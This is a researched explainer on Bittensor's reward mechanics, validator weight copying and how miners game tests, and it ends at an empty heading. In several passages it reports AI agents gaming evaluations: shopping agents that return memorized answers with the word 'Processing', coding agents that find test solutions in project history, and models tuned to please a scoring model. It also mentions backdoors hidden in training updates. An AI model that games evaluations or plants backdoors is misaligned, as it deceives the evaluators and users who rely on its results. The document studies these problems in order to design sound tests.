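Yuma Consensus is the rule that turns scores into payments. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are the only validators on a subnet with two miners, X and Y. Ana holds 40% of the stake, Ben 35% and Carl 25%. Each validator divides one point between the miners, and each miner's portion is called a weight. Ana and Ben each give X 0.2 and Y 0.8. Carl sees unusual quality in X, so he gives X 0.6 and Y 0.4.

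The steps below follow Bittensor's specification, *Yuma Consensus*. The blockchain first finds a consensus weight for each miner, which is the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake met or exceeded. Only Carl gave X more than 0.2, and he holds a quarter of the stake, so the consensus for X is 0.2. Ana and Ben together hold 0.75 of the stake, so the consensus for Y is 0.8.

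Any weight above the consensus then comes down to it, a step known as clipping:

clipped weight = the smaller of the validator's weight and the consensus.

Carl's 0.6 for X becomes 0.2. His 0.4 for Y is already below the consensus and stays as it is.

A miner's support is the sum of its clipped weights, each multiplied by the validator's stake. Every validator's clipped weight for X is 0.2, so X's support is also 0.2. Y's support is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Miners share their part of the rewards in proportion to their support, so X receives 0.2 / 0.9 = 22% and Y receives 78%.

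Validator trust is the sum of a validator's clipped weights. Ana and Ben each have a trust of 1.0, while Carl has 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Trust measures how much of a validator's scoring remains after clipping and, despite its name, doesn't measure the validator's past accuracy.

Validators earn their pay, called dividends, through bonds. A validator's bond with a miner is the share of that miner's support that came from the validator:

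bond = stake × clipped weight / miner's support.

Carl's bond is 25% for X and 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 14% for Y. His dividend is the sum of each bond multiplied by that miner's share of the miners' rewards, or 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.14 × 0.78, about 17% of everything the validators earn.

If validators keep submitting the same weights, there is a shortcut. The miner's support appears in both the bond and the miner's share, so it cancels out, leaving

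share of dividends = stake × trust / total of stake × trust for all validators.

For Carl this gives 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 16.7%. A validator's pay per token is therefore proportional to its trust.

| Validator | Stake | Weights for X and Y | After clipping | Trust | Share of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 44.4% |
| Ben | 0.35 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 38.9% |
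| Carl | 0.25 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.7% |

Bonds change gradually. Under the standard settings, each epoch's new bond counts for 10% and the previous bond for 90%, so a change in a validator's weights takes many epochs to have its full effect.

### Insight, error and fraud look the same

Carl would have earned 25% of the dividends by agreeing with Ana and Ben. Disagreeing cost him a third of his pay. His scores have at least three possible explanations: he may secretly own X and want to inflate its rewards, he may have made a mistake, or he may have noticed that X's work is excellent in a way Ana and Ben missed. The calculation uses only the stakes and the weights, which are identical in all three cases, so Carl loses the same amount whether he is dishonest, wrong or right.

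If Carl is a fraud, the rule works well. His scores raise X's share of the miners' rewards from 20% to only 22%, instead of the 30% it would have reached without clipping, and he is penalised for the attempt. But if he is the best judge on the subnet, the rule has kept his knowledge from having much effect and penalised him for sharing it.

The penalty can also build up over time. Carl has 25% of the votes but earns 17% of the dividends, so if everyone adds their earnings to their stake, his share of the votes shrinks. Backers who want a higher return also have a reason to move their tokens to Ana or Ben. Validators who can recognise good work can therefore gradually lose influence if most others can't.

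Bonds were partly meant to prevent this. In principle, a validator who recognises a good miner early builds up a large bond with it, then profits when the other validators recognise it too. But the standard settings calculate bonds from clipped weights, which removes the reward for being ahead of the majority. Carl's bond with X is 25%, no more than his share of the stake.

Suppose that after a long disagreement, Ana and Ben accept that Carl was right and adopt his weights. In the next epoch Carl earns about 21% of the dividends, still less than his stake would normally bring, because his old bond with Y is small. If the owner had switched off the penalty on bonds, Carl would have earned 22% during the disagreement and about 35% just after it ended.

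Bittensor acknowledges that the full penalty may be undesirable, because it also penalizes honest validators who explore promising new miners. The reason to keep it is that it protects against collusion. In Bittensor's simulations of networks with 512 participants, an honest group with 60% of the stake faced a cabal that gave its own miners inflated scores. With the full penalty, the honest group kept its share of the stake if its miners produced at least 73% of the useful work. Without the penalty, its miners had to produce at least 78%.

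Collusion was also easier when honest validators disagreed more, since inflated scores then stood out less. With no variation in the weights, the honest group's miners needed to produce 60% of the useful work. That rose to 73% when the standard deviation of the weights was 40% of their average. Bittensor concludes that with that much variation, a cabal with 40% of the stake could eventually gain a majority if its miners produced 30% of the useful work. Validators who struggle to judge the work may well disagree more, so a capability gap could make the network easier to manipulate even if most of its validators are honest.

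These simulations assume that honest validators give objectively correct weights, so they show how well the rule protects a majority that is both honest and right. The rule gives the same protection to an honest majority that is wrong, and it penalizes a correct minority as if it were a cabal.

Like output agreement, Yuma Consensus has a lazy equilibrium. If Ana, Ben and Carl each gave both miners 0.5 without looking, they would earn the same as they do by agreeing after careful work. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a 2025 guide with the same title as the specification, describes the incentive as a reward for evaluations that predict where other validators will converge. Validators can make that prediction by evaluating carefully, but until recently they also had an easier way.

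### Why copying paid better than judging

Validators' weights used to be visible on the blockchain as soon as they were submitted, so a validator could work out the consensus from everyone else's weights and submit that. The Opentensor Foundation, which operated the blockchain, analysed this problem in a working paper, *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024).

The paper proves that a validator maximises its dividend in a single epoch by matching the consensus, provided the other validators' weights and the miners' rewards stay fixed. Raising a weight that is below the consensus increases the validator's bond with that miner. Raising it above the consensus does not increase the bond further, because clipping removes the excess, and it wastes weight the validator could have given to another miner.

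Copiers can even earn more than the validators they copy. Bittensor illustrates clipping with three validators who disagree strongly about three miners. The table adds their trust scores and a copier whose stake is too small to affect the consensus.

| Validator | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| V2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
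| V3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Consensus | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Copier | Very small | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.80 |

The consensus weights add up to only 0.8, so the copier scales them up to sum to 1. Clipping then reduces them to the consensus again, which gives the copier a trust of 0.8, the highest possible score. Without evaluating any work, the copier earns as much per token as V2, a third more than V1 and V3, and 19% more than the three validators' average.

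The copier's weights may be reasonable estimates, since a median of several opinions is often more accurate than any one of them. But the copier adds no information of its own, and if every validator copies, there are no independent evaluations left to take the median of. *The Weight Copying Problem*, a Bittensor guide for subnet owners, acknowledges that many large validators used this strategy in the past and earned more per token than honest ones. These validators may have been able to evaluate miners, but they had no financial reason to make the effort.

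Banning copying would require a way to recognise it. The working paper describes two validators whose weights rise and fall in the same pattern, so that each appears to be copying the other after a delay. An honest validator with a slow connection might always report a little after the rest and look like a copier. If the rules gave priority to whoever published particular weights first, someone could briefly publish a wide range of weights and then accuse everyone else of copying.

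### Hiding the weights

The paper's solution is commit-reveal. A validator first publishes a commitment, a scrambled code calculated from its weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and if the validator changes the weights, the code no longer matches. Later the validator reveals the weights and the random number so that the blockchain can check them against the code. Without the random number, the same weights would always produce the same code, and a copier could recognise weights it had seen before.

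A copier then has only old weights to use, and it loses money if the miners' relative performance has changed. In the paper's example, performance switches at random between two patterns, so old weights are wrong half of the time. Honest work then pays better than copying if the expected loss from using old weights exceeds the cost of evaluating the miners. The proof covers one epoch at a time and applies only if performance changes enough. It doesn't show that performance on real subnets changes that much.

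The researchers replayed about two days of real weights and stakes from 30 subnets in May 2024. They added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake on each subnet, which always submitted the latest consensus it could see. They then hid the weights for increasingly long periods, up to nearly a day, and compared the copier's dividend per token with the median validator's.

| Shortest delay at which the copier earned less than the median validator | Number of subnets |
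|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 10.8 hours | 9 |
| 13.2 to 22.8 hours | 6 |
| None of the delays tested | 10 |

On ten subnets, copiers earned at least as much as the median validator, however long the weights were hidden. Even where a long enough delay pushed copiers below the median, the loss was modest. On five subnets, they still earned about 95% of the median.

A copier that earns a little less than the median still has a reason to keep copying, even though its backers have a reason to leave. It could instead stake its tokens with an honest validator, who would take a commission, 18% by default at the time. Copying is therefore the better option unless it earns less than 82% of what an honest validator earns. The copier's earnings did not fall that far on any of the 30 subnets.

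The comparison left out the cost of evaluating miners, so it made honest work look more attractive than it was. The replayed weights also came from a period when anyone could copy them. If some of the real validators were copying, they would have slowed changes in the consensus and kept old weights accurate for longer. A network that had hidden its weights from the start might have done better.

Longer delays also hurt new miners, who have to wait longer for validators' scores to count and may lose their place on the subnet before that happens. On most subnets, hiding the weights for more than about six hours made little further difference to the copier's earnings. On a few, a longer delay increased the copier's earnings, and the researchers could not explain why.

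Copiers had the greatest advantage on subnets where validators' weights were furthest from the consensus. This fits the three-validator example, in which the copier profits from the others' disagreement. It is also a problem for subnets whose work is hard to judge, because when honest validators disagree for that reason, each of them loses pay to clipping while the copier does not.

### Making old weights more costly

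A companion paper, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), proposes a second measure called liquid alpha. It adjusts bonds at different speeds for different miners, instead of at the same speed for all, to make copiers lose more when a miner suddenly improves.

The researchers simulated a copier who was five epochs behind. When one miner's performance jumped sharply, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of the dividends from 0.71% to 0.53%. When the jump was small, it reduced the copier's share by only about 6%, and after eight epochs it began to help the copier. In tests on three days of real data, liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to make copying less profitable than honest work. This happened on eight subnets, and on two of them the delay fell from 15 epochs to 7. The results leave out subnets where neither measure was enough.

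Both measures are now part of the network. According to Bittensor's *commit reveal weights enabled*, new subnets hide weights by default and reject any that validators submit openly. Validators can encrypt their weights so that the blockchain reveals them at a set time. Subnet owners can also turn on liquid alpha together with a revised bond calculation, which Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* presents as fairer to validators. An upgrade in August 2026 gave owners a choice of liquid alpha modes.

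The default delay is one epoch, though Bittensor's *commit reveal period* explains that owners can extend it to 100. In the 2024 simulation, a one-epoch delay made copiers less profitable than the median validator on only five of the 30 subnets. Those subnets and the rules have since changed, so the figure is not an estimate of how common copying is today, but it suggests that an owner who keeps the default may get little protection.

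Bittensor tells owners in its guide that hiding weights makes copying impossible, but also warns that nothing can prevent copying if the miners' ranking hardly changes, because old weights remain accurate. It advises owners to design tasks on which miners must keep improving. The guide gives no figures for how much copying has fallen since the network began hiding weights.

Validators can therefore easily copy rankings in a subnet where one miner stays far better than the rest, because yesterday's ranking is still correct today. For the same reason, the copying does little immediate harm. But if the leading miner later finds a way to produce worse work that looks the same, fewer validators will be examining it.

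Hiding weights on the blockchain also can't stop validators from sharing them privately before they commit. The working paper suggests deterring this with spot checks and large penalties for wrong scores. If one piece of work in a hundred is a test, a penalty of about a hundred times the gain from cheating makes cheating unprofitable. The researchers left this idea for future work. For tasks without ground truth, such as summarising text, they proposed peer prediction.

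### Two years of records

Lui and Sun made the first large study of how Bittensor's rewards worked in practice. They collected 6,664,830 daily records from all 64 subnets then active, covering 121,567 wallets over nearly two years. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they may have an interest in the result, though the records are public.

On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. The richest 1% held less than half of the stake on only three subnets. These percentages are hard to interpret because the wallets include those of miners, who need little stake and have no vote. Some subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in the data, far more than can take part at once, so the totals must include many that joined and later left. On a subnet with 10,000 wallets, the richest 1% is 100 wallets, which is a large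 group for a conspiracy.

A more useful measure here is Lui and Sun's Herfindahl-Hirschman index for validators alone, which is the sum of the squares of each validator's share of the stake. Wallets with almost no stake barely affect it. The median subnet had an index of 0.06, the value for about 17 validators with equal stakes, any nine of whom would form a majority. The most concentrated subnet had an index of 0.47, so one validator must have held at least 47% of the stake. When measured across all participants, not just validators, concentration was lower on larger and older subnets.

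So on a typical subnet, a fairly small group of validators could have set the consensus, and on a few subnets, one validator could almost have set it alone. The records don't show whether anyone did.

Lui and Sun also measured the correlations between stake, performance and reward. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

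| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that stake drives rewards far more than quality does. The data don't support a claim that strong, because "performance" here means agreement among validators. For validators, it is the trust score from the worked example, where Carl's score was 0.6 whether he was right or wrong. Because the score measures agreement, a validator that copies others can have the highest score on the subnet.

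The measure for miners reflects quality even less. In Bittensor's specification, a miner's trust is the share of its support that remains after clipping. In the worked example, Y has a trust of 1.0, and X has 0.67 because clipping removed a third of its support. A very poor miner that every validator gave a weight of 0.01 would also have a trust of 1.0, because the validators agreed about it, but it would earn almost nothing. One would therefore expect a weak correlation between trust and rewards even if the network paid every miner exactly what its work was worth. Bittensor has since stopped calculating trust.

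The correlations with stake also have simpler explanations. Validators are paid in proportion to their stake, so a correlation near 1 confirms that the formula works as written. Comparing validators' earnings per staked token would have better tested whether their judgment mattered. Miners' rewards don't depend on their own stake under Yuma Consensus, but miners who earn a lot can keep their tokens staked, so high rewards may have led to large stakes instead of the reverse.

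Lui and Sun propose giving validators with high trust scores a larger share of the rewards, partly to discourage weight copying. This would probably encourage copying instead, because copiers choose their weights to maximise trust, while a validator with an unusual but correct opinion loses trust for expressing it. Their proposal to cap how much stake can count towards a validator's vote makes more sense, since a majority would be harder to assemble. However, a large holder could try to evade the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets.

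### Since the 2025 redesign

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a major redesign. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide rewards among the subnets. The redesign gave each subnet its own token and made the division depend on the market instead. Lui and Sun expected this to change the concentration of stake substantially, so their figures may not describe the current network.

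Later evidence is more limited. Maymin followed the subnets' tokens for 406 days after the redesign, but studied investment returns, not validators' accuracy. FlowSniper Research, which analyses the network's data, reported in a commentary on a 2026 upgrade that four validators had "won" 91% of subnets, and that one had won 52% outright. Winning a subnet need not mean holding most of its stake, so these figures are not comparable with Lui and Sun's. They also come from a much less thorough source, but they are consistent with a few validators having influence across much of the network. One possible reason is that TAO staked outside the subnets still counts towards a validator's vote on each of them. In July 2026, Bittensor reported that nearly half of all TAO was staked this way.

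Null Consensus, a planned alternative to Yuma Consensus that subnet owners could choose, would stop paying validators for agreement. The validator with the most stake would set the miners' rewards, and validators would earn dividends in proportion to stake alone. In late November 2026, Bittensor was still testing it ahead of approval for the main network.

Validators would then gain nothing by copying, and Carl could disagree without losing a third of his pay. But his opinion would not affect the miners, and he would earn just as much if he never looked at their work. The quality of the scores would depend on whether the largest holder could judge the work and cared enough about the value of its tokens to do it properly.

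## How contributors game validators' tests, and which tests hold up

Even a diligent, honest validator can reward the wrong thing, because miners learn what its test measures. Validators on a Bittensor subnet normally share one scoring rule, so a miner who finds a weakness in it can fool all of them at once. Most accounts of gaming come from subnet operators, who want to show that they have fixed the problem, or from competing miners. These accounts show which kinds of gaming are possible, but not how common each kind is.

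### Memorized answers

Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a subnet, run by Schilbe's team, that pays for the best shopping agent, an AI program that finds products to match a customer's request. Validators tested each agent on a public set of shopping problems, and the top agent earned the reward. Within weeks, agents that did no shopping dominated the ranking. They matched each problem to a stored answer, gave the single word "Processing" instead of any reasoning, and scored over 90%.

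At first, miners cheated by submitting code with the answers in plain text. When the team began scanning the code for stored answers, miners disguised them. The team then moved the deciding round to unseen problems and added an AI judge that lowers the scores of agents that show little reasoning. The validators had run the original test correctly, but a score alone doesn't show whether an agent found a product or looked up the answer.

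### Copied work

Subnet 9 ran a competition to train language models. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024), the operator's own account, explains that validators measured how well each model predicted random samples from a public collection of web text so large that memorizing it was impractical. The best model received about 96% of the reward. Miners had to publish their models, so anyone could have downloaded the leading one, altered it slightly and claimed a tiny improvement. To prevent this, a new model had to reduce the prediction error by at least 0.5% to beat an older one.

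The rules also gave a miner in first place no reason to publish a better model, since it would only give rivals a better starting point. The most profitable strategy was to hold back improved models until someone else took the lead. Macrocosmos responded with a threshold that shrinks over time. It also warned that miners could alter a model so that it still scored well but was hard for rivals to train further.

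Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* later acknowledged that winner-takes-all rewards had encouraged hoarding. In the redesigned subnet, miners run a program supplied to them and help train a shared model. *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks* (Quinque, Brady and Cruz, 2026), also from Macrocosmos, says that miners now compete by finding cheaper, better-connected hardware and no longer innovate. The redesign therefore removed much of the opportunity for gaming by taking away miners' freedom to find better methods.

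Copying was also a concern on Ridges, a subnet for AI agents that fix software problems. The subnet's page, Agentao, advertises more than $10,000 a day for the top agent once it passes a manual check for malicious code. In September 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Ridges AI*, the team reported that a coordinated group was exploiting the system. The team began withholding miners' code until after evaluation so that nobody could copy an agent and submit it first. Crypto Pilote, in *Synthetic data and anti-cheat solutions*, adds that miners must change at least 1.5% of their code between versions. That rule stops exact copies but doesn't require the new version to be better.

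### Answers shaped to a scoring model

Miners on Affine, Subnet 120, submit language models that write out a thought and then choose the next action in a task. The score depends mainly on how much more probability a larger model, the teacher, assigns to its own answer when given the thought. A thought can therefore score well by pointing to the teacher's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A thought that led to a better action than the teacher's could lose points.

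Miners train for this score directly. In *R1008*, ibuki95 describes training a model to prefer thoughts that raise the teacher's score. *Affine SN120 mining harness* (2026), a miner's set of tools, includes a way to predict the margin between a challenger and the leader before submitting, without running the teacher. The prediction costs $5 to $8, compared with about $33 for a full trial, and accounts for 90% of the variation in the margin. Miners can therefore screen many versions and submit only the most promising.

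None of this breaks the rules, and the models may also be reasoning better, but the score can't show whether they are, because miners are optimizing for it. Affine has also had a memorization problem. In August 2026 the validator closed a loophole that had let miners train on the test material, and the collection of test items grew from 9,871 to 18,384.

### Four tests that a weaker judge can run

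Repairs like these come after someone has noticed the problem. In its policy *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, the validator Crucible Labs puts the burden of proof on whoever reports an exploit. If the exploit is confirmed, Crucible asks owners to stop all payments on the subnet until they have fixed it. Four kinds of test are meant to make cheating unprofitable from the start.

| Test | What the judge has to do | What a pass shows | What it leaves out |
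|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with disputes | Recheck a single step | The contributor ran the agreed program correctly, provided someone would have disputed an error | Whether the program gives a good answer |
| Measured effect | Compare a model's prediction error before and after an update | The update improved predictions on the sampled text | Harm that does not show up in that error |
| Hidden problems | Obtain new problems with known answers | The contributor can solve new problems of that kind | Work for which nobody has an answer key |
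| Later outcomes | Wait, then compare | The forecasts were accurate | Questions that resolve too late or never |

### Rechecking a single step

Suppose two companies train the same model from the same data and return different results. Both started from the same point, so there must be a first step at which their calculations differ. A client who can't afford to repeat the training can find and recompute only that step.

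*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system that uses this idea to outsource computations from the Ethereum blockchain. The contributor publishes fingerprints of the computer's state at evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that differs from their own. They repeat this for the steps between that point and the one before it, until a single step is left. Ethereum's network then checks that step. With ten fingerprints a round, narrowing a million steps down to one takes six rounds.

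*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. Several of the researchers work for Gensyn, the company that developed Verde. The referee finds the first training step at which two providers' results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each stage, settling a dispute means repeating less than 6% of the training.

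This works only if honest providers get identical results, but different chips can round the same sum differently. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of operations. It added about 60% to the compute needed to run or train a small Llama model. Since at least two providers do the same work, the total compute is several times that of running the program once. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much compute as running it.

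The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The referee lacks only computing power, because the program specifies exactly what each step should produce. A judge who doesn't know what a good research plan looks like has no such specification. Since any departure from the program counts as an error, the test cannot reward a contributor for finding a better method.

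### Why checking stops paying

Truebit's designers thought it unrealistic to rely on even one honest participant to check results without pay. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) had called this problem the verifier's dilemma. The computers that add transactions to a blockchain are supposed to check one another's work for free, but those that spend time checking fall behind in the competition for rewards. Teutsch and Reitwießner say the dilemma temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

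Paying people to find errors works only while errors are common enough to make checking profitable. Suppose Ana spends $1 to check a result and earns $100 for catching a wrong one. If one result in 20 is wrong, she expects to earn $5 per check. Contributors who keep getting caught then stop cheating. Once only one result in 1,000 is wrong, she expects to earn 10 cents per check, less than the $1 it costs, so she stops checking and contributors can safely cheat again.

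Harsher penalties don't solve this, because they reduce how much checking is needed to deter cheating without changing the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile for Ana. Suppose cheating saves a contributor $5 if it goes unnoticed and costs $95 if Ana catches it. Cheating stops paying once she checks more than 5% of results. If the penalty rises to $995, checking 0.5% is enough, but Ana's bounty is still $100, so she will check only if at least 1% of results are wrong. A $1,000 bounty would lower that rate to 0.1%, but no bounty can lower it to zero, because Ana would then have no errors to find.

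Truebit's remedy is to plant errors. Each contributor prepares and commits to both a correct and an incorrect answer. A random draw, whose result checkers can't see, then determines which answer the contributor presents. The incorrect one comes up about once in 1,000 tasks, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot. The contributor then reveals the correct answer to the client and proves that the error was planted.

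Ana now has a reason to check even if nobody cheats. If a check costs $1, she has to win at least $1,000 for each planted error she finds. The jackpot must be larger than that, because everyone who reports the error shares it, including the contributor who presented it. Each claim pays half the jackpot if there are two claims, a quarter if there are three, and an eighth if there are four, so Ana can't raise her winnings by posing as several people.

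Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the scheme would cost the client 5 to 50 times as much as the task, on top of paying for the task itself. Because claimants split the jackpot, an attacker could also submit a hundred claims, reduce everyone's winnings to almost nothing and drive honest checkers away. The designers advise checkers to choose tasks at random so that an attacker can't predict which ones they will skip. With an average of five honest checkers per task, a false result would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected. These claims rest on reasoning about the design rather than measurements of its use.

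*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpot with a requirement that several contributors each submit an answer. If they disagree, the answers go to the dispute procedure. This makes payments steadier and prevents checkers from doing nothing.

In the verifier's dilemma, checkers can redo the computation and need only a reason to do it. Planted errors would help less if the checkers lacked the ability. Truebit can plant any wrong answer, because checkers see only the answer's hash and have to redo the task to spot the error. But someone planting flaws in a research plan could use only flaws they understood, and checkers would learn to look for those.

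### Measuring what an update does

Recomputation requires everyone to follow the same program. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, wanted to let contributors improve on it. Their scheme, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor's Subnet 3, where anyone with suitable hardware can help to train a shared language model. Each contributor trains the model on some text and submits an update, a set of proposed changes to it. The validator tries out the update and calculates

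score = loss before the update - loss after it,

where loss is the model's error in predicting sample text. An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498 scores 0.002. The validator doesn't need to know how the contributor produced the update, and testing one takes far less computing than training. The text itself supplies the ground truth, because it shows which word actually came next.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks contributors against one another and builds a rating for each over time. In simulations, a contributor who trained on twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, and one whose copy of the model was out of date fell behind.

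Contributors could still copy someone else's update, or register several times and submit the same one. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor their own portion of text. An honest update should improve the model more on that portion than on random text. Each time the validator tests a contributor, it records a plus if the update does this and a minus if it doesn't. A copied update has no advantage on the copier's portion, so the pluses and minuses cancel out. The final score is the contributor's rating multiplied by the running average of these marks, so the copier's score falls towards zero.

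Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a language model. It learned faster than a conventionally trained model in the first half of the run, but the two finished with similar test results. The researchers suggest contributors processed more text than required or tuned their updates to lower the loss immediately. Gauntlet pays contributors for improving the model in the current round, which may not be the best way to improve the final model.

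In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used the scheme to train a model with 72 billion parameters. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on five of the other six tests. Open participation evidently didn't ruin the model. But most of the researchers work for the company behind the project, and there was no comparison run without Gauntlet, so it's unclear how much cheating Gauntlet prevented.

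A contributor could also do harm that the loss doesn't reveal. Arun and colleagues mention backdoors, hidden behaviours that a malicious trainer builds into a model. An update containing a backdoor could still improve predictions on ordinary text. The 2025 paper on Gauntlet acknowledges that some malicious behaviour may escape the scheme, and that one extreme update could do damage before the validator downgraded its sender. The system rescales updates to limit that damage, so that no single contributor dominates.

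### Problems nobody has seen

In the shopping competition, agents must now reach a qualifying score on the public problems before they compete on hidden ones in the same categories. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems, and the team removed several agents that relied on stored answers. The account gives no scores for those races.

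A race appears to use about 30 hidden problems. If each is marked right or wrong, an agent that solves 55% of such problems on average will typically score about 9 percentage points above or below that by chance. Thirty problems are enough to expose an agent that only memorized answers, but too few to rank two good agents reliably.

Problems also stop being hidden once validators have used them, and validators can leak them to miners. Even when a problem is new, an agent may be able to find the answer elsewhere. The US standards agency NIST describes coding agents that found the solution to a test problem in the later history of the same software project. IQ.wiki reports that performance on Ridges fell from a high of 88% to about 17% or 18% on a mixed set of problems. The drop could have occurred because agents were fitted too closely to the earlier problems or because the new test was harder.

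A validator that starts with the answer can sometimes set a problem it couldn't solve itself. Quinque, Brady and Cruz give the example of a hash, a scrambled code like those that hide validators' weights. The validator picks a number, publishes its hash and asks contributors to find the number. Few useful tasks work this way. Even for those that do, the authors add, it can be hard to score an answer that is only partly right.

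The AI judge in the shopping competition is a weaker safeguard. It rewards agents that compare products and explain their choices, so miners have a reason to make their agents' explanations convincing, whether or not the agents used that reasoning to reach their answers.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts are graded against outcomes that neither the judge nor the contributor can know in advance. On Numinous, Subnet 6, miners submit programs that estimate the probability of future events, and validators score them once the outcomes are known. Forecasters usually define the Brier score as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

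TAO Daily's *How a Miner on Numinous (Bittensor Subnet 6) Outperforms Gemini* reports that the top miner scored 0.177 over 600 events and did better than Google's Gemini. The article is promotional and doesn't give Gemini's score. It also picks out the best of about 221 competing programs, so luck probably contributed to the top miner's lead.

It takes many outcomes to identify the better forecaster. Suppose many unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first can expect a better score by only 0.01 per event, while chance typically shifts the difference between their scores on a single event by about 0.09. After roughly 340 events, the expected lead is twice as large as the typical effect of chance. A network can use this test on forecasts of next week's events but not on forecasts for the next century, because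 it can't collect enough results in time.

### Paying miners to pass for validators

Many tasks have no program to recheck, no answer key and no outcome to wait for. For these, Quinque, Brady and Cruz propose a guessing game, which Macrocosmos has used on Subnet 1. A validator or a miner answers a question, and other miners guess whether a validator or a miner wrote it. Miners earn points for guessing correctly and for writing answers that others mistake for a validator's. Validators' answers should be better because they have more time. Macrocosmos' *Apex deep researcher* gives validators about three minutes and miners 20 seconds.

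The game gives miners a reason to produce answers similar to the validator's more quickly, and nobody has to define quality. But because it measures resemblance to the validator's answers, it depends on the validator being the stronger party. If a miner wrote better answers than the validators, the other miners could learn to recognise those answers, and the miner would then earn more by making its answers worse.

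## Simulated networks where small models score larger ones

Macrocosmos' guessing game depends on validators being stronger than miners. Proof of Quality is designed for the opposite case, in which small AI models score the answers of much larger ones. The network combines the scores and pays the contributor according to the result. It also pays each judge more the closer that judge's score is to the combined one.

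Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Quality*, proposed the scheme as a low-compute alternative to checking a contributor's computation. Every judge runs the same small model and receives only the question and the answer. To prevent copying, judges keep their scores encrypted until enough have been submitted, much as Bittensor hides validators' weights. The model gives the same score for the same input, so honest judges agree exactly and an invented score stands out. Agreement therefore shows that the judges ran the model, but doesn't show whether its scores reflect the quality of the answers.

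A small test suggested that a small model often can't score larger ones reliably. Zhang and colleagues compared the small model's scores with GPT-4's ratings of answers from five larger systems, using 100 questions. The correlations ranged from -0.06 to 0.35, and three of the five were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The researchers concluded that the small model can detect missing information but not subtle differences in accuracy. Its scores also varied so little that a judge who submitted 7.8 out of 10 every time, without running anything, would typically have been within about half a point of them.

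### Rewards and trust

Researchers at DGrid AI, a company building such a network, have since let judges run different models, so that honest judges can disagree. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, pay each judge

reward = a × (1 - distance / 10) - b × cost,

where distance is the gap between the judge's score and the combined score on a scale from 0 to 10, cost reflects how slow the judge's model is, and a and b are constants that the network chooses. Contributors earn more for a higher combined score and less for slowness. They also pay a penalty if the score falls below a threshold.

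Suppose three judges give an answer 8, 7 and 3, and the network uses the mean, 6, as the combined score. If a is 1 and cost is negligible, the judges earn 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The judge who gave 3 scored the answer far below the other two but earns only slightly less.

In one version, each judge also has a trust weight, which determines how much its score counts towards the combined score. After every job, the network calculates

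new trust = old trust × (1 + r × (0.5 - distance / 10)),

where r controls how fast trust changes, and upper and lower limits keep the result within bounds. A judge loses trust only when its score is more than five points from the combined one. If r is 0.1, trust in the three judges rises by 3%, 4% and 2%, so even the one who disagreed most gains. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary small disagreements can push many judges up to the upper limit. Once all the judges are there, the trust-weighted mean is just a mean.

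They also concede that the method is circular. The network measures a judge's trust by its distance from the combined score, but the judges who are already trusted largely determine that score. If the judge who gave 3 was the only one to notice a serious error, its trust still grows more slowly than the others'. The other judges' scores then count for more on the next job, which moves the combined score further from that judge's score. The researchers suggest adding occasional tasks with stronger supervision as spot checks.

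### A judge whose scores ran backwards

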